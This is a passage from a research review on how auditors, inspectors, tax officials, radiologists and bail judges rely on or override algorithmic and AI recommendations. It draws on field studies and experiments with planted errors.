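None of these experiments included a condition in which the AI was clearly wrong and the auditor had the evidence to notice. In the bank case, the evidence in the file favoured Clark & Miller because the bank had left out the index least favourable to it, so a larger adjustment looks like better auditing. If the bank had instead used all three indices and the AI had missed one, seniors who moved only 40% of the way to the AI's estimate would have demanded an unwarranted adjustment of $11.2m. Those with a human specialist would have demanded $19.8m, so aversion to the AI would have reduced the error by almost half.

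Even the averse seniors would have made a large mistake in that reversed case, unless they had noticed the faulty index and proposed no adjustment. Only an experiment that varies whether the AI is right can show whether they would have done so.

Most real tools are often right but not always, and auditors may learn how accurate they are. Aghazadeh, Lambert and Ulla find in *Differences in Algorithm Reliance for Operating and Reporting Decisions* that a high but imperfect accuracy rate increases reliance on an algorithm less than reliance on a human adviser, particularly in financial reporting. This fits with Dietvorst and his co-authors' findings on people who see an algorithm err. It also makes it hard to predict how experience will affect the seniors' caution. Commerford and his co-authors suggest that auditors may rely on AI more as it becomes familiar, but add that regular users will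 also see it fail.

Estimates may not be typical of what auditors use AI tools for, either. *Study on the Potential Utilization of Generative AI in Audit Practices* (Noma, 2025) reports a survey of audit regulators by their international forum. In 2024, 88% of the regulators often saw audit firms use automated tools to check journal entries, the individual records that make up a company's accounts, and 55% often saw firms use them to assess risk. The survey covered automated tools generally, so not all of this was AI. With a tool that lists suspicious journal entries, the most serious mistake may be an omission error, in which the auditor misses a problem the tool didn't flag. An auditor who routinely discounts AI valuations could still make this mistake often.

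### Accountants who use generative AI at work

Field evidence comes mainly from people who prepare accounts rather than audit them. Choi and Xie (2025), in *Human + AI in Accounting*, surveyed 277 accountants and analysed records from 79 small and mid-sized firms that used AI-powered accounting software, which sorts transactions into categories and flags problems. According to Murray (2025), in *AI Is Reshaping Accounting Jobs by Doing the “Boring” Stuff*, accountants who used AI supported more clients each week, finished monthly statements 7.5 days sooner and spent 8.5% less time on routine processing. Their ledgers were also 12% more detailed. For example, the software might help an accountant split a general payroll category into bonuses and benefits.

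Senior accountants tended to step in when the AI's confidence in its answer fell. Junior staff were more likely to accept its output even when the software had marked it as uncertain, and they gained less from using it. This looks more like automation bias than anything in the valuation experiments. But CFO Dive quotes Choi and Xie as saying that less experienced accountants may also "under-utilize the AI's suggestions". The same accountant can accept a doubtful category for one payment and change a correct one for the next.

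Accepting an uncertain suggestion is not necessarily a mistake, because the software may still be right more often than a junior accountant working alone. The quality measures don't show how many accepted suggestions were wrong, since an accountant can put an expense in a category that is very specific but wrong. Faster monthly statements could mean that the software saves work or that people check less. The accountants were not complacent, and 62% of those surveyed said they were concerned about AI errors.

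The accountants in the sample were also fairly favourable to AI. Choi and Xie worked with a company that sells accounting software, and *Some good news for human accountants in the face of generative AI* (2025) notes that nine of the 277 accountants worked for that company, while almost all the others used its products. Accountants who choose to adopt AI may already be better organised than those who don't, which would make the AI look more helpful than it is. The accountants were also mostly doing bookkeeping. Murray reports that more complex areas, including auditing and valuation, were still largely untouched by AI.

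Generative AI might also harm an auditor's judgement even when the auditor never accepts a wrong answer from it. In *How Does Generative AI Automation Affect Auditors’ Motivation and Judgment Quality?*, Holmstrom and Peters predict that auditors who hand a task to AI will feel less in control, less skilled and less connected to their colleagues, and will then do worse on the next task, even if they do it alone. The paper is a registered report proposal, which sets out a study's design and predictions before data collection, so it contains no results.

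Holmstrom and Peters plan two experiments. In the first, junior auditors will either complete a loan-loss task themselves or prompt an AI to do it, then answer questions about their motivation and take a short reasoning test. In the second, more senior auditors will do the same kind of task and then make a separate audit judgement. Some of them will first rank a list of reasons for finding their work rewarding, to see whether this offsets any loss of motivation. Holmstrom and Peters chose a loan-loss task that the AI can complete properly without help. If the senior auditors' later judgement still suffers, using AI could lower firms' audit quality even when its output is correct, and checking that output more carefully would not fix the problem.

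## Whether inspectors and tax auditors follow algorithmic rankings in the field

AI tools usually give inspectors and tax officials a ranking of cases rather than an estimate, and field studies can record which of those cases they pursue. In Boston and Senegal, they often passed over the cases the algorithm selected. The Boston inspectors probably found fewer violations as a result. In Senegal, officials uncovered more tax evasion in the cases they chose themselves than in those the algorithm selected.

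Inspectors can use a ranking to decide where to look, but they still have to find out what is wrong there. A camera system that marks a crack on a photograph of a rail, by contrast, supplies the finding itself. These field studies mostly concern rankings, so they provide more evidence about how reviewers choose cases than about whether they would catch a false finding.

### Boston's restaurant inspections

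Boston's 20 to 30 health inspectors are supposed to visit every restaurant at least twice a year, but they don't have time. The city therefore wants them to prioritize the restaurants with the highest risk to public health.

Glaeser, Hillis and colleagues (2019), in *How Does Compliance Affect the Returns to Algorithms?*, describe a pilot they ran with the city in February and March 2016. Each inspector first ranked the restaurants in their district using their own judgment. They then received a list that mixed their own top choices with those of two algorithms. The simple algorithm ranked restaurants by their average number of violations at past inspections. The complex one, a random forest, combined the predictions of many decision trees and used both past violations and data from the review site Yelp.

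The list was in random order, and the city asked inspectors to work down it. The inspectors knew that the city's data team had added restaurants that seemed likely to have violations, but did not know that an algorithm had picked those restaurants.

The researchers scored each inspection by the violations it found. A minor violation, such as a building defect, counted for 1 point; a critical one, such as fruit flies, for 2; and a direct risk of food-borne illness, such as poor refrigeration, for 5. Restaurants in the inspectors' own top 20 averaged 8.2 points, compared with 12.7 for the complex algorithm's top 20 and 12.2 for the simple algorithm's, both about 50% more. Yet inspectors visited 61% of the restaurants in their own top 20 and only 31% and 32% of those in the algorithms' top 20s.

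These figures count a restaurant once for every list it appears on. In a later draft, Glaeser, Hillis and colleagues, in *Decision Authority and the Returns to Algorithms*, separate the restaurants that only one method ranked highly:

| Who ranked the restaurant in the top 20 | Restaurants | Share visited | Average points at those visited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspectors only | 293 | 58% | 6.8 |
| Complex algorithm only | 108 | 27% | 11.8 |
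| Simple algorithm only | 97 | 29% | 11.7 |
| More than one method | 176 | 30% | 14.5 |

By this measure, the restaurants that only an algorithm picked had over 70% more points than those that only the inspectors picked. If the inspectors had swapped 100 visits to their own picks for visits to 100 of the algorithms' unvisited picks, they would have found about 500 more points, an increase of roughly a fifth. This assumes the unvisited picks were as bad as the algorithms' picks that inspectors did visit. The complex algorithm did no better than the simple one, although the sample was too small to rule out a sizeable difference.

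The published version, *Decision authority and the returns to algorithms* (Kim, Glaeser and colleagues, 2023), keeps the drafts' main findings that both algorithms predicted violations substantially better and that inspectors were less likely to follow them than to follow their own rankings. It is slightly less critical of the inspectors than the drafts, because it attributes the overrides partly to the department's other aims, but it concludes that inspectors did not substantially improve on those aims overall.

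Algorithm aversion is an unlikely explanation, since nobody told the inspectors that an algorithm was involved. They may have preferred their own judgement to anyone else's. The pilot also made them commit to a ranking before they saw the alternatives, which could have anchored them to it. Glaeser and colleagues doubt this, because inspectors did not normally plan their visits in advance and knew that the city would add restaurants to their lists.

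### Whether the Boston overrides were mistakes

Inspectors visited 361 of the 1,042 restaurants on the lists. They could not have visited them all, so the question is whether they skipped the right ones.

When the city later asked inspectors why they had not followed the recommendations, they most often cited distance. They said the recommendations ignored it, and that they had tried to visit the closest restaurants while giving priority to the riskiest. The records only partly support this explanation. Glaeser and colleagues found that inspectors often went to a restaurant farther away than one the algorithm had recommended and they had not yet visited. The restaurants that inspectors ranked highly were not significantly more overdue for a visit, at 181 days since the last inspection, compared with 165 for the simple algorithm's picks and 153 for the complex one's. They were also not clearly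 more popular or more prone to serious violations.

Habit may explain more of the inspectors' choices. People involved in the pilot said inspectors associated violations with certain kinds of restaurant, including chains, seafood restaurants and older businesses. The restaurants that only inspectors ranked highly had been open for 7.3 years on average, compared with 3.2 years for the simple algorithm's picks and 1.7 for the complex algorithm's. About 10% of the inspectors' picks were chains, while the complex algorithm picked none.

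Fairness is harder to judge. In the 2019 draft, Glaeser and colleagues report that both algorithms were more likely than inspectors to pick restaurants serving ethnic cuisine, that some inspection departments are sensitive about this, and that a city using such an algorithm would have to add its own fairness constraints. If past inspectors were stricter with immigrant-owned restaurants, their records would make those restaurants look worse than they are, and an algorithm trained on the records would send inspectors back to them. An inspector who overrode it would then be correcting an injustice, even if the inspector found fewer violations as a result. But the later draft does not include fairness when it tests for inspectors' other aims, and neither draft gives evidence that inspectors overrode the lists for that reason.

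The evidence for the algorithms is also incomplete, because nobody knows how many violations the unvisited restaurants had. If inspectors visited the algorithms' picks that they already suspected, those restaurants would have more violations than the unvisited picks, and the algorithms would look better than they were. Glaeser and colleagues found that inspectors had not favoured the restaurants nearest the top of the algorithms' rankings, but this check can't detect suspicions based on information missing from the algorithms' data, such as a new owner or a smell from the kitchen. The violation counts also depend on how thorough inspectors are, which may decline as they tire over the day.

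Judged by the department's main aim of finding violations, the overrides were probably mistakes on average. The five-point gap is large, and inspectors could have produced all of it only if they were very good at picking out the worst of the algorithms' suggestions.

### What other inspection departments do

Kim and colleagues also interviewed 55 departments in other American cities about how they choose which restaurants to inspect. Some had run pilots that used data to set priorities, and every one left inspectors considerable freedom to decide. Boston's arrangement was therefore typical, and a department that buys a better algorithm may get little from it unless it also specifies when inspectors can depart from the ranking.

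The later draft reports that over 70% of the first 29 of these departments rated the importance of inspectors' discretion at 4 or 5 on a five-point scale. One manager gave the example of restaurants near a baseball stadium, which get busier when the season starts and are then more likely to neglect hygiene. An algorithm that relies on past inspections might miss that. However, the interviews record only what managers believe about discretion, and nobody tested whether it led to better choices in their cities.

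One department gave its 36 inspectors algorithmic recommendations, but 39% never used them and only four used them every week. Boston kept experimenting for a few years, then went back to its old system, which used only the number of inspections required and complaints from the public.

Interviews with front-line officials who use such tools produced similar findings. In *From satisficing to artificing*, Snow found that most combined the tool with their own judgement, some ignored it, and few simply deferred to it. This evidence is weaker than Boston's records because officials who defer without thinking may not notice it or may not want to admit it.

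### Choosing tax audits in Senegal

In Boston the algorithms' choices were better than people's, but a larger experiment in Senegal found the opposite. Tax inspectors there used to choose all the companies they audited. From 2018, the tax administration used a risk score to select some of the companies, and *How to target enforcement at scale?* (Bachas, Brockmeyer and colleagues, 2022) compared the results.

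For full audits, in which a team visits the company, each tax office chose half the cases and the other half were selected by score. For desk audits, which one inspector does from the office, each inspector chose 45% of the cases, another 45% were selected by score, and the remaining 10% were picked at random. The score measured discrepancies between a company's tax returns and what others had reported about it, such as customs records and government payments. It also measured how unusual the returns were for that kind of company. The researchers used a simple formula so that inspectors could understand it.

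*Algorithms and Bureaucrats* (Bachas, Brockmeyer and colleagues, 2025) reports that audits chosen by the algorithm were 17 percentage points less likely to take place than those chosen by inspectors, and detected 47% less evasion. They also cost more relative to what they recovered, and they did not reduce corruption. The 2022 draft reported much smaller gaps. Inspectors were four percentage points less likely to start an audit chosen by the algorithm, and those they did start were five points less likely to uncover evasion. The payments demanded did not differ significantly between the two groups.

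The size of the shortfall is uncertain. In an earlier abstract, Bachas and colleagues put it at 89%. The shortfall may reflect the inspectors' behaviour as well as the algorithm's choices, since audits that are not carried out detect nothing and inspectors may have worked harder on the companies they had picked themselves. The 2022 draft acknowledges that inspectors could do this, despite pressure from their superiors to treat all cases equally.

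Still, the inspectors seem to have had information that the score lacked. In the early results, audits selected by the score were more likely to find evasion than those selected by inspectors when the score included customs or payment records for the company, and less likely when it did not. Such records covered only about 28% of taxpayers. The researchers also had few past audit results to learn from. They later estimated that even a machine-learning model would have only moderately increased the amount of evasion detected.

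### When officials know more than the data

A second experiment in Senegal shows that officials' knowledge isn't always an advantage. Knebelmann, Pouliquen and Sarr (2026), in *Discretion versus algorithms*, studied how the tax administration valued over 41,600 properties in Dakar. Officials used their own judgement in half of the neighbourhoods, while in the other half an algorithm set the values from satellite images and property features that officials recorded on site. The researchers compared both sets of values with valuations by certified professionals.

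The algorithm's valuations were 45% closer than the officials' to those of the professionals. A version that used no information from officials was 56% closer, an improvement that arose because officials had recorded some features wrongly. Officials undervalued expensive homes in particular, so owners of the most valuable fifth of properties faced an effective tax rate of 1.7%, while owners of the cheapest fifth faced 3.8%. Officials made the same mistake when they valued properties from photographs in a test where they had nothing to gain, which suggests ignorance rather than corruption. They were less likely than the algorithm to overvalue the cheapest properties.

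These officials never saw the algorithm's figure, so the experiment doesn't show whether they would have followed it. It does show when following it would have paid. Knebelmann and colleagues had 4,916 professional valuations from which to build their algorithm, and Boston's programmers had the results of more than 30,000 past inspections. The tax audit score had no comparable record of right answers. The audit inspectors were also more skilled at their task than the field officials were at valuing property. (The professionals' valuations served both to build the Dakar algorithm and to judge it, but it also beat the officials when the researchers tested it on properties it had not seen.)

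People may also know things about each other that aren't in any database. *Automated Assignment and Bureaucrat Productivity* (Ferreira and Cermeño León, 2026) describes an experiment at Peru's environmental enforcement agency, where legal analysts decide whether to penalise companies for violations that inspectors have reported. Managers normally choose which analyst gets each case. For 56 of the 95 analysts in the study, an algorithm chose instead, based on each case's complexity, legal deadline and likely duration.

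When managers assigned the cases, analysts finished about 40% of them on time. Assigning cases by algorithm lowered this by about five percentage points and made no detectable difference to fines or to how often companies appealed. Ferreira and Cermeño León think managers did better because they gave complex cases to experienced analysts. The algorithm had little chance of doing this because the agency ran it before hiring 34 of the analysts. The agency also showed analysts a suggested completion date for some cases, which raised on-time completion by about four points, mainly for cases that managers had assigned. The algorithm was therefore more useful as an aid to managers' assignments than as a replacement for them.

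The Peruvian result is tentative. In the researchers' most careful test, the p-value for the five-point drop was 0.07. Managers were also assigning cases to fewer analysts than usual, and may have taken more care over each one. The algorithm in Peru assigned cases to analysts, whereas the one in Boston selected restaurants to inspect. The experiment supports the idea that discretionary decisions can reflect useful information, but it is not evidence that inspectors are right to override a risk ranking.

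### Machine-made checklists in Norway

The Norwegian Labour Inspection Authority uses AI at two stages of its work, one of which is choosing workplaces to inspect. EU-OSHA's *The future role of big data and machine learning* says that the tool that helps with this choice appears to identify high-risk companies with considerable precision. As Boston shows, a precise ranking is of little use if inspectors don't follow it.

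The other tool helps inspectors once they arrive at a workplace. In *Creating Explainable Dynamic Checklists via Machine Learning to Ensure Decent Working Environment*, Flogard, Mengshoel and colleagues built a program that writes a checklist for each workplace. It selects from 1,967 questions that inspectors had used in almost 60,000 earlier inspections, favouring those most likely to reveal a violation at that kind of business. As the inspector answers, the program suggests further questions and shows which answer prompted them.

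Seven inspectors volunteered to try it in 2022. They found an average of 6.0 violations in 69 inspections with the new checklists and 3.7 in 171 inspections with the ordinary ones. Most of that difference disappears within industries, because the inspectors used the new checklists mainly in hotels and restaurants, where violations are common:

| Industry | Violations per inspection, ordinary checklist | Violations per inspection, machine-made checklist |
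|---|---|---|
| Hotels and restaurants | 7.50 | 9.03 |
| Construction | 2.88 | 2.94 |
| Others | 2.78 | 3.53 |

Flogard and colleagues call the increases in hotels and restaurants and in the other industries significant, but either increase could be due to chance if the reported margins of error are standard errors, as seems likely. The better evidence is the share of questions that revealed a violation, which rose from 42% to 53% in hotels and restaurants and from 15% to 22% in the other industries. This comparison is also limited, because the inspectors chose which workplaces to visit and the checklists were not assigned at random.

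The inspectors marked 13% of the questions as not relevant, and 25% in construction, where the tool helped least. They were more receptive to the questions that the program added during a visit, which the researchers had encouraged them to accept. About half of those revealed a violation, and inspectors said they had found problems they would not normally have thought of. The Norwegian inspectors were much more receptive to their tool than Boston's were to their algorithms, but they were volunteers, and following a suggestion meant asking one more question rather than travelling across town.

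The trial also showed that a tool's accuracy on past records can be a poor guide to its performance in the field. Two tests on old data had suggested that 32% or 50% of the program's questions would reveal violations, but the figure in the field was 24% after adjusting for the mix of industries. An office that told its inspectors to expect either test figure would encourage them to trust the program too much.

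### From where to look to what is there

A checklist is more specific than a ranking, but the inspector still has to answer each question. In Senegal, Bachas and colleagues tested something closer to a finding by giving inspectors, for some desk audits, the main risks that the score had detected at the company and the detailed records behind them. This made inspectors more likely to start the audit but did not significantly increase the amount they recovered. Knowing why the algorithm had flagged a company apparently made the audit easier to begin, but proving that the company owed more was still hard.

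The risks of relying on the tool also change as its output becomes more specific. If a Boston inspector ignores a good recommendation, the records show that the restaurant went unvisited. An inspector who follows a bad one usually finds a clean restaurant and has wasted an afternoon. Officials are less likely to recognize a bad recommendation if the high score makes them more suspicious of whatever they find, which is a concern with risk models such as the one Dutch tax officials used for childcare benefits.

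When inspectors use image or sensor systems, a site visit may not catch the system's errors. Suppose a camera system examines photographs of a railway bridge and marks three cracks, and the inspector checks all three on site. By Boston's measure, this inspector has followed the tool perfectly. But if the system missed a fourth crack and the inspector looked only at the marked places, that omission error would not show up in any record of visits. The Norwegian inspectors seem to have noticed a similar problem with their checklists. They asked for a feature that would explain why certain questions had been left out.

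## Whether experience protects against overreliance

An inspector has to know what belongs on a checklist to notice that something is missing. Experienced reviewers should therefore spot more of an AI tool's mistakes than novices do and overrely on it less. But people who know a subject well also tend to trust their own judgement, so they may reject more of the tool's correct answers. Experiments give some support to both predictions, and suggest that years of service are a poor guide to which reviewers judge well when to override the tool.

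### How both predictions can be true

Allen and Choudhury, in *Algorithm-Augmented Work and Domain Experience*, call the two effects ability and aversion. As evidence of ability, they cite an experiment in which novices could use an AI patent search tool well only when they had access to expert examiners' knowledge.

The two effects can coexist. Suppose again that a tool produces 100 findings, 95 of them right. A junior auditor catches one of the five wrong findings and rejects three right ones, while a partner catches four wrong findings and rejects ten right ones. The partner overrelies less but underrelies more, and makes 89 correct decisions compared with the junior's 93. The firm should still prefer the partner if a missed error does more than about 2.3 times as much harm as a needless rejection.

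Allen and Choudhury looked for both effects among 154 IT support workers at a large Indian technology company, who fix problems by finding the right set of instructions among about 7,000. A new tool suggested instructions and could carry them out. Its top suggestion was right about 90% of the time. Most workers received four problems to solve by hand and the same four to solve with the tool. Only those with moderate experience solved significantly more problems with the tool than by hand. The least experienced did worse with it, and the most experienced did about equally well either way.

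The newest and the most experienced workers often handed problems back unsolved even though the tool had offered the right instructions, apparently for different reasons. The problems the newest workers gave up on were harder, taking their peers about nine minutes longer than the ones the newest workers attempted, while those the most experienced workers gave up on were no harder than the rest. When workers attempted a problem with the tool, the more experienced were more likely to solve it, although this trend narrowly missed statistical significance in the strictest test.

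In interviews, senior staff said they could not run a fix "blindly" when it might bring down an important server. They felt responsible for side effects that a junior colleague might not think of. An experienced auditor may hesitate over an AI finding for the same reason, even without believing it is wrong.

The organisers made sure that the tool's list always included the right instructions. The experiment is therefore a much better test of underreliance than of overreliance, because overreliance requires wrong suggestions.

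### Radiologists who saw wrong ratings

The clearest test of how overreliance varies with experience comes from medicine. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to rate breast X-rays on BI-RADS, a standard scale that helps doctors decide what to do next. The radiologists believed an AI system was suggesting a rating for each image, but the system was simulated. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave them reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

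| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (11) | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced (11) | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced (5) | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the suggestions were right, the three groups did almost equally well, so the veterans showed no sign of underreliance. When the suggestions were wrong, the veterans gave the correct rating more than twice as often as the novices, but they still got most of these images wrong. The moderately experienced group did barely better than the novices, though they did resist better when the suggested rating was too high. According to RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), the veterans had more than 15 years' experience on average, so the protection may take a long time to develop. There were also only five veterans, and they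 may have been unusually good radiologists.

The figures do not transfer directly to a working clinic, let alone an audit firm. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, points out that the system was simulated and its error rate was high. With a more accurate tool, radiologists would see fewer errors but might also check less. The comparison also involves different images, and if the 12 with wrong suggestions were harder to rate, some of the drop would have happened without any AI.

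In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025) avoided that last problem by having nine radiologists read the same 20 brain scans twice, at least four weeks apart. The radiologists read each scan once unaided and once with commercial software that marks possible aneurysms (bulges in blood vessels). Half of the scans contained at least one false mark.

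Reading unaided, the three novices were certain in 19 of 30 judgements that there was no aneurysm where the software placed a false mark. When they could see the marks, they were certain in only seven, and they recommended a follow-up MRI scan 21 times instead of nine. Three moderately experienced radiologists went from 18 certain judgements to 14, and three very experienced ones stayed at 19. The false marks seem not to have affected the very experienced radiologists, whereas those in the mammography experiment were only less susceptible.

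The novices also gained the most from the software when it was right. The share of real aneurysms they found rose from 69% to 100%, while the veterans, who already found 94% unaided, had little room to improve. Telling novices to distrust the software might therefore do more harm than good. Radiologists who recognise a false mark also do not always override it. Two of the nine said they would feel compelled to follow up the software's findings for legal reasons, even if they doubted that there was an aneurysm.

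### Practice at the task and length of career

Practice at a specific task may protect against overreliance more than years in the profession do. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* describes a simulation in which misleading AI output nearly halved early-stage radiology trainees' accuracy on images that showed cancer. Accuracy held steady among more advanced trainees, who had completed a dedicated period in breast imaging. They were still at the start of their careers, so focused practice may have given them protection that the moderately experienced radiologists in the mammography experiment largely lacked.

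*Friend or Foe?* separates task experience from seniority in a field study of people who assign standard codes to medical records. Workers who had done more of this task benefited more from an AI tool. Senior workers benefited less because they trusted it less, according to INFORMS's *Artificial Intelligence Will Not Put You Out of Work* (2023), which suggests that their broader responsibilities made them more wary. The senior IT workers gave a similar reason for their caution. Promoting the best reviewers may therefore make them better at judging the tool but less willing to use it.

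Experience may also protect reviewers less when the tool overlooks a problem. A radiologist can use knowledge of anatomy to check a spot that the tool has wrongly marked, but an omission gives no spot to check. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a study in which ten readers used a commercial AI tool. Of the cancers the tool missed, readers detected a median of 71% unaided and 39% with the tool. The same readers became better at dismissing its false alarms. The article does not break down results by experience, so veterans may have done better than these medians.

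An older study by Povyakalo and colleagues, cited in *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (Roy, Rashid and Mia, 2026), gives reason to doubt that experience protects against overreliance. The study examined computer prompts for people reading medical images. The prompts raised the share of problems found by the least able readers by 1.6 percentage points, but lowered it by 14.5 points for the six best. Able readers have more to lose when a tool misses problems, because they would have found more of them without it.

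### Experts who discount good advice

A later experiment by Logg, Minson and Moore provides some of the evidence that experts underrely. They gave four questions to 301 people recruited online and 70 national security professionals, most of whom were US government employees or contractors. One question again asked them to guess a stranger's weight. The others asked for the probability of business and political events, such as Britain formally starting to leave the European Union before July 2017. Everyone saw the same advice, which the researchers attributed either to other people or to an algorithm.

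The online participants gave more weight to the algorithm. The professionals heavily discounted the advice under both labels, so they did not show algorithm aversion in the strict sense, but ignoring much of the advice still seems to have made their forecasts less accurate. The two groups forecast about equally well when they thought the advice came from people, but the online participants did better than the professionals when they thought it came from an algorithm.

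For one forecast, the advice gave only a 12% chance that a Western government would impose sanctions over a cyber attack by the end of 2016, but one did so two days before the deadline. Ignoring the advice was the better choice in that case, but the professionals were still less accurate across the three forecasts combined. The groups also differed in more than expertise. For example, 67 of the 70 professionals were men, compared with about half of the online group. The accuracy result had a p-value of 0.042, so it is only suggestive.

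Expert doctors also sometimes rely too little on AI. In *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence*, a study of a disease of the esophagus, experts were more likely than non-experts to abandon a correct diagnosis even though the AI agreed with it. Non-experts were more likely to use a correct AI suggestion to fix a wrong diagnosis.

### Auditors whose skills are losing status

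Logg and her co-authors attribute experts' resistance to overconfidence in their own judgement. Peecher, Pietsch and colleagues (2026), in *What's Really Behind AI Aversion in Auditing?*, offer almost the opposite explanation for auditors. They think experienced auditors feel threatened because their firms now praise digital skills that many of them lack, and that rejecting AI-supported advice is a way to defend their professional identity.

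Two experiments tested this with highly experienced auditors recruited through major audit firms in the Netherlands. The auditors first ranked their professional skills. Most put analytical thinking and problem solving near the top, and data analytics and IT near the bottom. Some then wrote about their strongest skills and others about their weakest.

The auditors then received an audit case that seemed unrelated to the writing. A client's management had chosen an aggressive discount rate, the rate that converts expected future income into a value today. If the rate is too low, an asset looks more valuable than it is. A human specialist advised the auditors that the rate was aggressive. All the auditors received the same advice from a specialist with the same qualifications, but some read that the specialist had relied heavily on AI and others that the specialist had relied on it less.

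Auditors who had written about their weakest skills discounted the advice more when it relied heavily on AI, and thought the specialist less competent. This difference disappeared among those who had written about their strongest skills. According to Moone, the second experiment added a neutral group, who wrote about their commute. Auditors who had written about their strengths gave the AI-reliant advice more weight than this group did. Peecher and colleagues interpret this to mean that many auditors already feel inadequate without being reminded of their weaknesses. They suggest that firms talk about "skill building" instead of "upskilling", which can imply that auditors are not skilled enough now.

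Overconfidence alone does not easily explain this result. If auditors rejected the advice because they thought too highly of themselves, reminding them of their strengths should have made them reject more of it. But a threatened identity cannot explain all of auditors' caution about AI, since the seniors in the 2022 loan-loss experiment discounted its advice after only about four years in the job. Peecher and colleagues recruited no novices for comparison, so their experiments do not show that long experience causes the defensiveness.

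The specialist's advice was also right every time. Auditors who discounted it accepted more of management's aggressive estimate, so in this case their resistance to AI made them less sceptical of the client. If the specialist's AI had been wrong, the same writing exercise might have led auditors to accept an inaccurate estimate.

### Novice and experienced auditors looking for fraud risks

Experienced auditors do not always resist AI. *Auditors Once Feared AI Would Take Their Jobs* (Wyle, 2025) describes an experiment in which novice and experienced auditors assessed the risk of fraud, some with generative AI and some without. Novices with AI identified more relevant risks than experienced auditors without it, but experienced auditors with AI identified the most. Wyle does not name the study or give any figures, and he runs the audit business of Thomson Reuters, which sells software to audit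 firms.

Even if the account is accurate, the result tells us more about the AI's usefulness than about auditors' reliance on it. A count of relevant risks does not show how many irrelevant ones the auditors accepted or how many real ones they overlooked because the AI had not suggested them. Auditors can also accept help easily when listing possible risks, because they can add the AI's ideas without giving up any of their own. Experts may be much less receptive when the tool contradicts a conclusion they have already reached.

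### What marks out the best bail judges

Bail judges provide some of the best evidence on whether experts' overrides improve decisions. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) covers 62 judges and 37,855 cases in a large American city. The judges decided whether to release defendants before trial, and the law allowed them to consider only the risk that a defendant would miss court or be arrested again. An algorithm scored that risk and recommended release or detention. Judges overrode 12% of its recommendations to release and 54% of those to detain.

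A judge who releases more people than the algorithm recommends may be willing to accept more risk. Angelova and colleagues therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. For a judge who released 80% of defendants, they asked how many of the 80% with the lowest risk scores would have missed court or been arrested again.

Answering this required estimating how detained defendants would have behaved if released, which nobody could observe. The court assigned judges to cases almost at random within each shift, so different judges saw similar defendants. Some judges released nearly everyone below a given score, and the researchers could use those judges' results to estimate how the defendants whom stricter judges detained would have behaved.

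They estimate that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and that 69% did worse than if they had chosen at random whom to release. The 69% figure is particularly uncertain, with a standard error of 14 percentage points. On average, the judges' choices raised the rate of missed hearings and new arrests by 2.4 points. Of the defendants they released, 15.9% missed court or were arrested again. The estimate for releasing everybody was 14.7%, so on average the judges detained people who posed less risk than those they released.

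The other 10% of judges did better than the algorithm. Judges who performed well overrode it about as often as the others, so greater obedience does not explain their results. Years of experience, a law degree and past work as a prosecutor did not predict performance. Police work was the only background that did, with former officers about 25 percentage points less likely to be in the better-performing group. With 62 judges, the study could have missed a modest benefit from experience, but a large one seems unlikely.

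Better and worse judges also overrode the algorithm for defendants who looked similar on the information it used. They seem to have differed in how they used information it lacked. To test this, Angelova and colleagues modeled judges' decisions using only the information available to the algorithm. The better judges outperformed the model of their own decisions, so the additional information apparently helped them. The worse judges did less well than theirs, which suggests that they would have done better by applying their own habits consistently to the algorithm's information and ignoring the rest.

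In a survey, the better judges put more weight on mental health, substance abuse and whether a defendant could afford bail, while the worse judges put more weight on demographic factors such as race. The worse judges also gave too much weight to an out-of-state address, which is a poor indicator of risk, and reacted strongly to unrelated cases. After hearing about a different defendant arrested for a serious violent crime while on release, they became more likely to detain people with low risk scores. NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024) reports that their release rate fell by up to about 12 percentage points, with no similar fall among the better judges.

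Tax officials and safety inspectors could make the same mistake. After a fatal scaffolding collapse, an inspector may start overriding low risk scores for every building site, even though the accident is not evidence about the other sites. Overriding a score because a site has changed its contractor since the last visit is different, because that information is relevant and the model may not have it.

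Judges' performance was fairly stable, with a correlation of 0.64 between the first and second halves of their cases after adjusting for statistical noise. An office could therefore identify its better reviewers by checking how their overrides turned out, but not by looking at seniority. Most offices would struggle to do this now because managers choose who handles which case and nobody follows up on the warnings that reviewers dismiss.

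## Whether reviewers catch errors planted in AI output

In experiments with errors planted in AI output, people usually caught the ones they could see by comparing the output with its source, such as a wrong digit, but missed most of those they could catch only by knowing the rules. People using a tool also made mistakes that people working alone hardly ever made. Very few of the participants were auditors or officials.

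### The simulated flight

The method of planting errors goes back to Skitka, Mosier and Burdick's simulated-flight experiment. According to Skitka's report to NASA, 80 students each completed eight sessions of about eight minutes. They used a joystick to keep a moving target centred while watching gauges and a map, and pressed a button whenever a gauge went into the red or their aircraft passed a marked point. There were 100 of these events. Half the students used only the instruments, and the other half also had an automated aid that announced events and told them what to do.

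The aid stayed silent at six of the events and gave a wrong instruction at six others. The researchers had told the students that the aid could fail and that the instruments were always right, so anyone who checked the instruments could have avoided all of these errors.

Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six events it did not announce, while students without it missed 0.18 of them. Students followed an average of 3.92 of the aid's six wrong instructions. Nearly a quarter followed all six, and only one student followed none. Yet students with the aid handled an average of 88.67 of the 100 events correctly, compared with 83.68 for those without it.

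Any one of these results would be misleading alone. People miss things in every monitoring job, so without the unaided group one could blame the missed events on boredom. Students also followed the aid's wrong instructions when accurate instruments on the same screen contradicted them, so the problem went beyond failing to notice things. The aid was still worth having if all events mattered equally, because students who had it handled about 11.2 more of the 88 events where it worked and about 6.2 fewer of the 12 where it failed.

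The aid would therefore have done more harm than good if each mistake it caused was more than 1.8 times as harmful as each mistake it prevented. This could easily happen at an audit firm whose tool is reliable on routine invoices but fails on the unusual ones that matter most.

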